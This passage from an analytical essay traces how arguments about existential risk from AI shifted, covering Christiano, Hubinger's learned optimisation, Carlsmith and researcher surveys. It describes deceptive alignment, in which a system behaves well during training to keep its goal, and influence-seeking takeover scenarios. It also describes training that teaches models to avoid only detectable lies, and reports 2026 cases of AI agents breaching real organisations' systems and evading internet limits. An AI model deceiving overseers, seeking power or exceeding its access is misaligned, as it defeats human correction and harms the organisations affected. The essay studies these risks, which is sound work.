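4. Society will come to depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once.
5. From then on, the influence-seeking systems will have no reason to keep behaving well.

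Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different aims would make influence useful, while the aim developers intend is a narrow target. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so it might already have roughly the right aim by the time it was clever enough to scheme. He still thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

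The collapse would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off many more. It could also happen quietly, with generals giving an order and finding that their automated army ignores it.

A later reviewer of *What failure looks like* recognised the second story as Bostrom's treacherous turn, spread across many systems. That seems right, since the systems in the story still have the wrong goals and convergent subgoals, and behave well only while it benefits them. The story also shows that a smooth rise in capability can end in a sudden change of behaviour. Christiano added that if takeoff were fast enough, the same problems would arise inside a single laboratory, and his expectations would then look more like the usual picture.

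### Goals that come from training

Christiano's second story depends on training giving a system an aim of its own. Three months later, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explained how this could happen. They distinguished what people optimise a system to do from what the system itself optimises for. People design a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap isn't trying to do anything. A neural network might be like the cap, or it might search through possible plans for those that achieve some objective. That objective is a learned goal, which the system acquires through training and which may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

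Suppose developers train an AI to find doors in mazes. They give it a point for each door, and in the training mazes every door is red and nothing else is. An AI that has learned to seek doors will get the same score as one that has learned to seek red things. The developers can see the difference only if they try a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. More training in the old mazes won't reveal it.

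In the older argument's stories, such as the one about King Midas, the machine pursues what people asked for, but they asked for the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues called this the outer alignment problem. The maze illustrates the inner alignment problem, in which developers reward the right thing but the system learns to pursue a different goal. Like Ngo, Hubinger and colleagues compared this with human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who may decide not to have children.

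Why would training produce a system that plans, rather than a collection of useful habits? Hubinger and colleagues offered a simple model. Training has a fixed amount of effort, P, to spend on a system that will face N different situations. It can spend some of this on making the system able to search for good actions by itself. A system that contributes x units of its own search in each situation costs f(x) units of training effort to produce. The remaining effort goes into ready-made habits, and since each situation needs its own habits, training has to divide it by N:

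Total for each situation = (P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose training has 1,000 units of optimization power to spend. With five situations, putting everything into habits provides 200 units for each, while putting everything into search provides 100, so habits do better. With a hundred situations, habits provide only 10 units for each and search still provides 100. The model suggests that AI trained on a wide variety of tasks is more likely to plan towards goals. The researchers called it a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it gave them a reason to favor Drexler's idea of many separate services, each with a narrow task.

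A system with the wrong learned goal might behave perfectly throughout training. The researchers thought it would do this only if it cared about what happens after the current round of training, knew what the training rewards, and expected the training to end. In their example, a robot wants to reach corner B of a room, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. It will make five trips, and training can change its goal only after the first or second. If it goes to B on the first trip, training corrects it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two trips, it keeps its goal and reaches B on the other three.

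This gives the treacherous turn a mechanism that fits machine learning and does not require a sudden jump in capability. The machine still maximises an explicit goal, though the goal now comes from training instead of its designers, because Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser as a system that searches for whatever scores well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Doubts about whether neural networks have consistent goals apply here too, and the researchers admitted in a footnote that internal search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for such goals. They believed that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous learned goals and did not know whether later ones would, so their conclusion was much weaker than Bostrom's.

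### Dangers from AI that does what it is told

Adamczewski also discussed three risks that don't require any failure of alignment: misuse, war between great powers, and the erosion of values through competition.

The misuse argument needs only two premises, that AI will make its owners much more powerful and that some owners will want to do terrible things. A dictator today needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems that always obeyed would remove this check. Solving the alignment problem doesn't help with this danger and could make it worse, because a disobedient AI is less useful to a dictator.

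In the argument about war, AI changes the balance of military power, and a government attacks while it still can because it fears falling permanently behind. The government only has to expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and the war could be just as deadly if the jump never came.

The third argument concerns things people value that don't help them compete. Suppose two companies are identical except that one keeps human managers, who decide more slowly and sometimes turn down a profitable deal because it would be cruel. If the other company takes its customers, the first must get rid of the managers or close. Every company might regret this result, but none could avoid it alone. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, included this among his four clusters of risk (Dafoe 2022). The others were great-power war; inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism; and the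 problems of control, alignment and political order.

All three arguments share the older argument's premise that AI will become extremely powerful, but little else. Adamczewski's view that such harm would rarely be existential is plausible for war, since people have recovered from terrible wars. It is less plausible for a dictatorship no one can overthrow or competition that never ends, because either could shape the whole future without killing everyone.

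### Longer versions

Adamczewski's complaint about the lack of detail was fair in 2019. Ngo's long 2020 report, *AGI safety from first principles*, was one answer. It argues that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, that these systems will be agents with large-scale goals, that those goals will conflict with human ones, and that the systems will therefore gain control of humanity's future. Ngo treated having goals as a matter of degree, which increases the more a system plans, adapts its plans and cares about distant results, so he did not need a theorem about utility functions.

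Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, went further and attached a probability to each premise. He argued that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
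3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look worth using.
4. Some of them will in fact seek power in this way and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it has permanently disempowered nearly everyone.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

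Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Multiplied together, they come to about 5%. Raising the third from 40% to 80% would double the result to about 10%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen above 10%.

He said he was trying to avoid relying on utility functions and would not assume a fast, sudden or concentrated takeoff. He kept the alignment problem and the claim that power is useful for many goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the claim about power, arguing that none of its leading defences supports a version strong enough for this kind of argument. The argument does need a strong version, because an AI might find some extra money or computing power useful without having any reason to disempower humanity, which is difficult and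 would have serious consequences if it failed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) develops Christiano's first story and the argument about competition more fully. Governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that lives on taxes from workers has to keep the workers reasonably healthy and content. If AI companies paid nearly all the taxes, and AI systems also did the policing, the government could ignore everyone else with few consequences. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a series of small improvements in AI could cause people to lose their influence permanently in this way, even if no AI system were hostile.

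*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume AI will improve without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment or a revolt could stop the investment that AI development depends on.

The following table compares the arguments with the older one.

| Argument | Needs a jump? | Needs an explicit goal? | Needs misaligned AI? | Existential in scale? |
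|---|---|---|---|---|
| The older argument | Yes, for most of its versions of a decisive lead | Usually | Yes | Yes, by default |
| Institutions pursue what they can measure | No | Yes, but a limited one | Yes | Arguably |
| Systems that seek influence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learned goals | No | Yes, but training creates it | Yes | Possibly |
| Misuse | No | No | No | Rarely, unless the result is permanent |
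| War between great powers | No, though governments may expect one | No | No | Rarely |
| Erosion of values by competition | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Carlsmith's six premises | No | No | Yes | Yes, with a stated probability |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | No | Yes |

The complaint that the arguments lack detail applies much less to those about misaligned AI now than it did in 2019. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matched its claims to Carlsmith's premises, and AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out each argument in steps, with counterarguments. Most of the remaining vagueness is in Carlsmith's fifth premise. It is fairly easy to imagine AI systems doing a great deal of damage, but much harder to say how many separate failures it would take to disempower everyone.

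### Is this only an agency problem?

Within weeks of Christiano's post, the economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objected that the post predicted a wildly unfamiliar result from a familiar problem. In economics, a principal pays an agent to do a job. The principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, so the agent can take a little extra, which economists call an agency rent.

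Hanson thought such losses should grow roughly in line with the value of the work. A principal who loses 10 on delegated work worth 100 might lose 100 on work worth 1,000, and would then keep 900 instead of 90. The losses would have to grow much faster than the benefits to produce a catastrophe, and Hanson knew of nothing in a very large literature that predicted this. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so as clever as they can be, yet still find modest rents. He asked his readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, and thought it far from obvious that the child would be better off with stupid ones.

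Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020, after asking Christiano what he had meant. Christiano told them that he expected ordinary rents but worried that the AI systems would keep them. Suppose people's wealth doubles from 100 to 200 while AI systems go from owning nothing to owning 800. People are richer, but they control only a fifth of the total and will be in trouble if there is ever a conflict. Christiano compared this with the rise of China, which makes Americans richer unless the two countries fight.

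Carlier and Davidson pointed out that economists measure the size of an agent's rents but don't study what the agent does with the money. If an employee buys a gun with his wages and shoots his employer, models of his employment won't have predicted it. Most of these models also assume that courts can enforce contracts. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.

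The reply works better for Christiano's second story than for his first. In the first, people seem to end up worse off because institutions are chasing bad measures, and Carlier and Davidson conceded that Hanson's reading of the original post was reasonable. Garfinkel had made the related objection that since the industrial revolution, people have relied on a growing number of imperfect measures and pursued them harder, yet life has mostly got better. The second story works only if AI systems can keep what they gain. If all their earnings go to their owners, and each system stops running when its task is done, they have no obvious way to accumulate power.

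Hanson's example of the child monarch is also less reassuring than he intended. Edward V of England was twelve when he lost his throne in 1483 to his uncle, whose job was to protect him. Other child monarchs kept theirs, partly because other powerful adults could restrain a regent. People who depend on AI would similarly need someone able to overrule it. Hanson noted that agency problems get worse when agents can easily coordinate, and copies of the same AI might coordinate better than human employees.

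Finally, Hanson compared working on AI safety in 2019 to worrying about cars in the year 1000, before anyone could know the details. His doubt was reasonable then, but researchers can now study real AI agents and how they fail.

### Why would people not fix the early failures?

Anyone who argues that the problem of misaligned AI could develop gradually has to explain why people would let it go on. Engineers usually repair products that fail, and Garfinkel expected them to do the same with AI. In a 2020 interview that Carlsmith quotes, he said that people presumably, or at least hopefully, wouldn't continue to create systems that kept failing in a "horrible, confusing way".

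Rohin Shah had already given one answer in his 2019 newsletter summary of Adamczewski's document. An early failure may be easy to see but hard to fix, and the system may still be useful because it is "aligned enough" for its work at that level of ability. A sales assistant that exaggerates in one conversation out of a hundred may earn its owner more than an honest one that is not yet ready, so the company has a reason to keep using it despite knowing about the fault. The same fault matters more when a more capable version takes over the company's negotiations.

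Shah nevertheless expected people to handle the problem, though he said this was mostly a general faith in humanity and he had no specific account of how they would do it. He and Christiano were among four researchers who told AI Impacts in interviews that they were fairly optimistic. All four thought machine-learning researchers would try to fix the problem as evidence of it grew. One sceptical reader replied that people in the field tend to apply fixes at random until something seems to work.

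That habit would be dangerous because of how models respond to correction. Suppose a model tells 100 lies during testing and its reviewers catch 80. The developers then train it not to tell lies like those. In the next test the reviewers catch none, but the model may still be telling lies like the 20 they missed. Carlsmith warned that a penalty for lying might teach a system only to avoid lies that people would detect. He also expected more capable systems to get better at predicting what people would catch. Obvious failures could then become rarer even if the systems were no safer. In the worst case there might be hardly any period of clumsy misbehaviour, since an AI that understands how power would be useful to it may also understand the risk of getting caught.

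Christiano added in *What failure looks like* that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, and it might take a medium-sized failure to persuade governments to pay for an expensive solution.

Even a good solution helps only if nearly everyone uses it. Suppose twenty companies can build dangerous AI, and each has a 95% chance of being careful. If their choices are independent, the chance that all of them are careful is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Carlsmith illustrated the temptation to use dangerous AI with a thought experiment about chimpanzees genetically engineered to be cleverer than people. They live in a laboratory and will design vaccines and win elections for anyone who gives them enough food and entertainment. Everyone knows they might seize power if they had the chance, but during a pandemic, or when a rival is already using them, somebody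 will let them out.

Accidents could then get worse for decades while governments argued about them, as one of Adamczewski's readers had imagined. Climate change is the usual comparison, and both sides use it. Garfinkel took some comfort from how slowly it has happened. Carlsmith pointed out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about the danger in the 1980s, and that the problem was still getting worse.

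The comparison between AI risk and climate change breaks down when people act late. Cutting emissions in 2050 will still prevent some warming, but after a certain date people might be unable to take power back from AI systems. Paul Christiano explained why in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where he compared the systems to 100 billion employees who do most of the world's work. People would have no other way to get that work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them.

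Garfinkel's expectation is most convincing for failures that make a product worse for the company that sells it. Carlsmith accepted this, and did not think companies would knowingly use AI that couldn't follow instructions. The expectation is weaker when the fault is profitable, harms someone other than the user, or doesn't show up in tests.

### Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

For years this argument was about hypothetical accidents. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the systems of real organisations, including Hugging Face, during security tests. Carlsmith had already said it should count as a warning if early systems lied to people, broke out of closed environments, accessed resources without permission or tampered with their rewards. Several of the 2026 cases closely fit that description.

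In some ways events went as Garfinkel had expected. People found the failures long before anything like a catastrophe, the companies published accounts of them, and outside investigators examined the largest one. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls, which slowed it down in a very competitive industry.

Other details support the pessimists. OpenAI says it worked out that its agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Anthropic's disclosure in July covered breaches going back to April. In September, after OpenAI's first pause, another of its agents got round limits on internet access during training, and the company paused more of its work. Both companies released new models within about two months of the summer's incidents. Shah's phrase "aligned enough" describes this fairly well,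 since the companies knew about the failures, tried to reduce them and kept selling a product that most customers found useful.

None of these cases shows an AI hiding a long-term goal until it was strong enough to act. The agents were working on tests, and METR thinks even the attack on Hugging Face was mainly about how one test was scored. The cases are therefore much better evidence about whether people notice and repair failures than about whether training produces systems like those in Christiano's second story. If reports of such incidents become rare in the next few years, the repairs may have worked, or more capable agents may have learnt what people can detect. To find out which, developers would need tests that an AI can't recognise as tests, or some way of reading its goals directly.

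## Whether researchers changed their minds, and why

After his exchange with Wei Dai in January 2019, Ngo suggested three ways the field's arguments could have changed. More than one could be true, and each should have left different evidence behind:

- New people. The older arguments attracted newcomers, who disagreed with them and worked out other views, while the original proponents kept theirs. If so, anyone who followed individuals for several years would find few changes of mind, and people's views would depend on when they joined.
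- Changed minds. Some of the original proponents came to see their own arguments differently. The best evidence would be the same person saying different things at different dates, or admitting to a change.
- Emphasis. Readers misunderstood the original proponents, or the proponents stressed some of their beliefs at the expense of others. If so, the supposedly new arguments should turn up in old texts.

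Ngo said he would be rather surprised if any one of these were mainly responsible for all the changes on his list. His categories also fit some people poorly. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in 2014, take up AI safety because of it, and stop believing its main argument in 2018. Ngo would count her among the new people, but she has also changed her mind. Much of the testimony about the shift comes from people like her, who once believed the older argument but didn't invent it.

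### What Garfinkel, Daniel and Shah remembered

Lempel and colleagues published their interview with Garfinkel in July 2020, about a year after recording it. Garfinkel then answered readers' questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. One reader asked what had gone wrong with the community's thinking about AI, and whether people had deferred to one another too much or nobody had examined the arguments.

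Garfinkel felt that something had gone wrong but wasn't sure what. He remembered that a few years earlier, effective altruists concerned with the long-term future had mostly thought that the risk from AI was very high and that AGI would probably arrive suddenly, and soon. The existing criticisms had all seemed weak. People had even debated whether to recommend a PhD in machine learning, since AGI might arrive before the students graduated. He was pretty confident that average opinion had shifted over the previous three years, with less belief in discontinuous progress and very short timelines, more varied concerns about AI, and a less gloomy mood. But he said his memory might be exaggerated, and asked whether other people's matched it.

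Max Daniel, a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, agreed that the concerns had become more varied, but said that nearly everyone he could think of who had a considered view in 2017 otherwise still held roughly the same one. He said that in 2017 one influential safety researcher expected AGI extremely soon, and in 2018 expected it even sooner, which was the opposite of the trend Garfinkel described. The only remark about PhDs that Daniel could remember was a joke by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that there would be time to finish one.

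Max Daniel also thought that most of the change had happened earlier than Garfinkel supposed. When he began talking to researchers in mid-2016, he could already make out the main positions of 2020, with MIRI on one side and Christiano on the other. By the summer of 2017 he often heard, sometimes from staff at important organisations, that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk". That summer Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy published his reservations about some of MIRI's research. Max Daniel attributed the shift to the arrival of a younger generation, many of them with a background in machine learning, who tended to agree with Christiano more than with MIRI. As some of them became prominent, he thought, the mix of views among the field's leading figures changed, though hardly anyone had changed their mind. He named Shah, Garfinkel and Adam Gleave, another safety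 researcher, as examples.

Shah replied that his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's. He also pointed out that none of the people Daniel had named came from machine learning. Shah had been a doctoral student in programming languages, Gleave had worked on distributed systems, Garfinkel was in international relations, and Christiano's doctorate was in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that they had all chosen to work on machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. He wanted to correct a story he sometimes heard, that the disagreement exists because people who like mathematics join MIRI and people who like machine learning go elsewhere. Daniel accepted the correction and edited his comment. As evidence against his own theory, he added that he had a background in pure mathematics and had long been sceptical of MIRI's research.

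Shah's correction rules out the newcomers' backgrounds as the explanation for the shift, but the shift could still have come from a change in who was in the field, since the people he described were still newcomers with different views. The correction matters because if they had studied both approaches and rejected one, their disagreement is at least some evidence about the arguments. It would be much weaker evidence if their training had simply given them different habits.

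The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an average can fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose twenty researchers each think there is a 60% chance of a sudden jump, and sixty more arrive who each think it is 20%. The average drops from 60% to 30%, although the original twenty still think it is 60%. Garfinkel was describing average opinion in a fairly large community, while Daniel was describing people who already had a considered view in 2017, which leaves out those most likely to adopt a new view from someone else. Daniel conceded that if many people had changed their views, they must have been people he rarely met, or else they had done so more than three years earlier.

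The two men's memories could both be accurate if researchers at a few organisations had moved away from the older argument by 2017 and the wider community had followed over the next three years. Shah suggested another explanation, that the differences were regional. He too had heard people say there might not be time for a PhD, but thought people might say this around San Francisco and not in Europe.

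A few individuals did report a change of mind. Garfinkel included himself among those who had become more sceptical of the older arguments. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, wrote in 2019 that about a year earlier he had stopped deferring to others on several important questions and begun assessing them himself. He now gave less weight to Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments. He found the case for discontinuous progress a lot less compelling than he used to, and when he tried to apply the rest to actual machine learning, it fitted badly. This is better evidence than general impressions of a community, because MacAskill was describing his own beliefs and gave reasons for the change. But neither he nor Garfinkel was an original proponent. (The public statements of those who were, mainly Yudkowsky and Bostrom, are a separate matter.)

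Daniel recalled that Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had moved the other way and come to take AI risk more seriously in 2016. This had large practical effects because of the money Karnofsky controlled.

### What the early writers had already said

The early texts support Dai's objection that several of the supposedly new arguments were old. When Yudkowsky set out coherent extrapolated volition in 2004, he already worried that the programmers might permanently fix their own present values, and one of his aims was to leave room for moral growth. This worry is close to Ngo's human safety problem. Also in 2004, ten years before *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described futures in which unchecked competition gradually eliminates everything people care about, and argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. In 2019, Adamczewski listed nearly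 the same danger among the recent arguments.

Dai gave no precursor for target loading, but a 2008 warning by Yudkowsky is one. Yudkowsky warned that an AI might learn something other than what its makers meant to teach it. He illustrated this with an old and possibly invented story about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network passed its tests but failed in use, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, and it had learned to recognise the weather. He lacked the later account of how training could produce a system that plans towards a goal of its own.

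In the older case, however, coherent extrapolated volition was a proposal for what goal to give a superintelligence. Unreliable human values made the right goal harder to find, but the catastrophe still came from one extremely powerful machine with the wrong goal. In Ngo's list, the unreliability of human values had become a separate reason to expect trouble, which a person could accept without believing in a sudden takeoff.

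When the early writers addressed the public, they also tended to stress maximisers. In November 2014 Edge.org published a discussion in which the psychologist Steven Pinker and others doubted that AI was dangerous. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) answered that people were worried because taking over the world would be a good idea for a superhuman AI with almost any goal function, not because they expected megalomaniac machines. A newcomer learning from replies like this would reasonably have taken maximisers to be the main argument.

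Since the early days, Dai had argued that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly, which makes the target for AI even smaller than it looks. This concern had not become one of the field's stated reasons. Ngo left it off the list, and Dai joked that he had evidently not pushed it very successfully.

A change of emphasis therefore explains the worries that people added to the older argument well, but it poorly explains why people rejected parts of that argument. Someone who now says that a sudden jump is unlikely, or that we can learn little about future AI from coherence arguments, is denying a part of Yudkowsky's case that he stressed, not bringing forward one that was neglected. Some people, including Dai, had denied these things early on. In the 2020 thread, Dai objected to one of Garfinkel's slides, which implied that the community had only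 recently noticed problems with the classic arguments. He linked to four of his own posts and comments, and said he had always been pessimistic about AI for reasons that the classic arguments didn't fully capture.

### A survey of seventy-five researchers

The largest body of evidence about what individual researchers believed comes from August 2020. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 of them replied. They asked each person to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely it was to have happened in each of these ways:

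- A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Clarke and colleagues called this the "Superintelligence" scenario.
- AI systems that seek influence turn on people, as in Christiano's second story.
- AI systems pursue what is easy to measure, as in Christiano's first story.
- Developments in AI lead to a war between humans that causes the catastrophe.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

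Respondents could also give some of the probability to other scenarios.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. The median for other scenarios was 20%, and most of the ones respondents described had never been made public. So by 2020, researchers did not generally think the scenario that had made AI risk famous was more likely than the newer ones. But worry about misaligned AI was still common. The median respondent gave the first three scenarios a combined probability of 50%.

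Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of them gave the "Superintelligence" scenario 5% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair dice roll).

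In the survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This is hard to reconcile with Daniel's impression that individuals mostly kept their views. Even if none of the 60 people who didn't reply had lowered their estimate, the share would still be about 38%, assuming everyone who returned the survey answered this question.

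Clarke and colleagues warned against reading too much into the figure, because respondents might have come to think that some other disaster would happen first without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible. Suppose that in 2014 a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, with 8 points from the "Superintelligence" scenario and 2 from everything else. The scenario makes up 80% of the total risk. By 2020 she has read about influence-seeking systems, war and misuse, and has raised her estimate for the other dangers to 12 points. The original 8 points haven't changed, but they are now 40% of the total. If respondents were thinking of the scenario's share of the total, many could truthfully say they had lowered their estimate while still believing everything in Bostrom's book. The distinction matters because, as Clarke and colleagues noted, almost all the other scenarios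 had come to people's attention only in the previous four years or so.

The published results don't separate respondents by when they joined the field. Someone who read Bostrom in 2016 and had doubts by 2020 counts towards the 69%, and so does someone who had been defending the older argument since 2005. Ngo would have counted the first as a newcomer and only the second as an original proponent who had changed their mind. The results also depend on people's memories of what they thought in their first year, and people who have adopted a new view can easily misremember how firmly they held the old one.

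The scenarios also overlap. If one company's AI learned to seek influence during training and then quickly overpowered everyone, a respondent could reasonably put the disaster under either of the first two headings. Jonas Schuett acknowledged in the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that the scenarios were not fully distinct. Clarke and colleagues also regretted naming one scenario after *Superintelligence*, since the book describes many. They had asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which presumably improved the answers but left out some opinions from people new to a topic.

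Measuring whether researchers changed their minds requires asking the same people the same questions again. Comparing the averages of two different surveys is a poor substitute. In the comments on *existential risk from ai survey results*, one reader was puzzled that surveys of fairly similar groups had produced quite different estimates of the danger. The reader suspected that people with high estimates were more likely to have answered this survey, or that something had led respondents to give higher figures than usual. The person who ran the survey had suggested, for instance, that a discussion on the forum might have influenced them. Such differences between surveys could easily be as large as a real change in opinion over three or four years.

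*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts in general, noted that there was still no good data on which safety arguments and scenarios experts found most plausible.

### How little colleagues knew about each other's reasons

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were fairly optimistic that advanced AI would turn out safe: Christiano, Shah, Gleave, Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bergal (2020) reported in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that all five seemed to expect progress without a discontinuity. The interviewers had chosen them for their optimism, so this doesn't show how common that expectation was. The interviews are more useful for showing what each person had and hadn't accepted.

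Shah doubted both premises. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he said that gradual takeoff was the biggest reason for his optimism, and that he would think people were doomed if he believed AI could go from below human level to far beyond it within a week. So he accepted much of what Bostrom said would follow from such a jump, but disagreed that one would happen.

His objection to explicit goals was less decisive. Like Garfinkel, he doubted that an AI's objective would be separate from its intelligence. Systems trained by reinforcement learning looked to him more like a collection of rules of thumb that happened to earn high rewards. He said this mostly made him less confident in the existing arguments and gave him no strong argument for safety. It also did not address the possibility that AI systems might slowly replace people in running the world.

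Gleave is perhaps the clearest example of a newcomer who had different reasons from the start. According to Rohin Shah's summary in a newsletter, Gleave found the traditional arguments unconvincing, partly because an AI would begin with no resources or legal protection and would have to be extraordinarily capable to fight all of humanity from there. He still supported safety work because some organisations were trying very hard to build AGI, success would transform the world, and the field did too little of the careful engineering that makes a system reliable. Nothing in the summary suggests that he once believed the older argument and gave it up.

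Hanson, watching from outside, also noticed the change. In his interview he said that more people seemed to have distanced themselves from the scenario he had debated with Yudkowsky, but that he had heard few new reasons for starting work so early. Elsewhere he compared the original worry, that one small team's mistake could destroy everyone over a weekend, to letting somebody experiment with nuclear weapons in a basement near a city. He said the people he talked to later mostly worried about losing control of particular AI systems in a competitive world with many of them. Daniel quoted this as possible evidence against his own account, though he thought many of those people would say Hanson had misunderstood them.

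Bergal was struck by how often the interviewees complained, without being asked, that people with different views didn't talk to each other. Gleave was bothered that he didn't know why others had reached different conclusions from his. Shah didn't clearly understand why MIRI expected a fast takeoff. Christiano said that even people in effective altruism who had tried hard to understand MIRI's pessimism mostly hadn't succeeded. In the 2020 thread, Daniel said he had shared an office for months with people whose views he thought were badly wrong, and had never discussed those views with them.

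This makes all the testimony about "the community" less reliable, including Garfinkel's and Daniel's. If people don't know what their colleagues think, a change in what they say about the field may be partly a correction of earlier mistakes. Garfinkel believed this had happened, and that people had often underestimated how uncertain and how optimistic prominent members of the community were. The error could also run the other way. When Bergal said that Shah gave an unusually high chance that AI would be safe, one commenter objected that she had given no evidence of how his estimate compared with those of other safety researchers.

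Publications are not a full record of opinion either. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, said that many ideas in the field existed only in people's heads and lunchtime conversations. If that was still true in 2024, some arguments that seemed new in 2018 and 2019 were probably much older. Daniel allowed that Christiano might have had the same concerns all along and was now explaining them more publicly.

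### Possible causes

Garfinkel didn't think new evidence about AI could fully explain the shift in arguments. The most obvious new evidence was the success of machine learning. He agreed that it had made some people more optimistic, because trained systems differ from the hand-programmed ones that many early writers seemed to have in mind. But machine learning had largely overtaken hand-programmed AI by the time *Superintelligence* came out.

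Some of the people around MIRI had not expected hand-programmed AI to reach AGI first. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one speaker said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and that anyone who put safety first would build something very different. To people who held this view, the rise of machine learning meant that developers were taking the dangerous route, so it gave them no reason to abandon the older argument.

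MacAskill said that the older arguments fitted machine learning badly. A reader replied that the main ones would still apply if deep learning produced systems that were extremely good at optimising a given objective, and thought that powerful systems that weren't good at this might be even more dangerous.

Machine learning may have mattered more by giving researchers who disagreed with MIRI other places to work. In 2010, someone who worried about AI but disliked MIRI's approach had few alternatives, but by 2017 they could join OpenAI, DeepMind or the centre in Berkeley where Shah and Gleave worked. Shah's account of how he and others chose their research is consistent with this, since he says they disagreed with MIRI before they moved into machine learning.

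One of Ngo's commenters had a more specific theory about why arguments relied less on recursive self-improvement. If an AI needed 500 separate mental abilities to take over the world, people could hardly build them all, so a writer explaining the danger would have to imagine an AI that built most of them itself. The successes of specialised systems suggested that perhaps five abilities would be enough, and developers could build those directly. The writer would then no longer need to include self-improvement, even if they still thought it was possible. The commenter concluded that the shift was mostly in emphasis, with small contributions from new people and changed minds.

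This theory fits Yudkowsky, who was relying less on self-improvement by 2017. But it explains only one of Ngo's four changes. Someone who thinks developers can build a dangerous AI piece by piece can still argue from utility functions and expect a sudden jump.

Garfinkel gave Christiano's post on takeoff speeds a lot of credit for the decline in belief in sudden jumps. But the post came out in February 2018, and Daniel had heard people say the previous summer that the Bostrom/Yudkowsky model was finished. The post can't have started the change, but it could have spread it by giving people outside a few offices a written argument to read and repeat. Christiano had also been publishing his own approach to alignment by 2016, so someone who found MIRI unconvincing could adopt another complete view of the problem, with research to do, instead of dropping the subject.

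Deference to a few authorities would explain why opinion could move so far without much new evidence. Daniel described some bizarre examples from 2016 and 2017, such as people analysing at length a short, cryptic remark that an acquaintance had passed on from somebody important. For a while, people around him were excited to hear that "people at OpenAI" expected AGI soon, though nobody was sure which people or how soon. He thought most of them, himself included, would usually have learned more from an online machine learning course.

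If eighty people in a community of a hundred defer to the same three colleagues, the average opinion can shift a lot when one of the three reconsiders. A survey would then show dozens of changed minds, though only one person had rethought the argument. Deference also fits the timing fairly well, since a few insiders shifted before 2017 and a larger change followed. MacAskill's account suggests that deference could also keep people from changing their minds, since he gave less weight to the older arguments once he had stopped deferring.

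Finally, the field grew and began to cover more subjects. Daniel credited Allan Dafoe with raising concerns that were really new, many of them about politics and war. A political scientist who joins to work on great-power conflict adds to the field's reasons for concern without disagreeing with Bostrom. This growth probably explains much of the increase in the number of arguments, but very little of the loss of confidence in the old ones.

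### Criticism that people could have written ten years earlier

Garfinkel told Dai he could see no clear reason why Christiano's 2018 post couldn't have appeared in the mid-2000s. The post relies on general points about how technologies improve and economies grow, and uses almost nothing learned from deep learning. Garfinkel also said that Hanson and Grace had published good criticism more than a decade before. So the arguments that seem to have changed people's minds were either available or easy to think of while those people still found the older case convincing.

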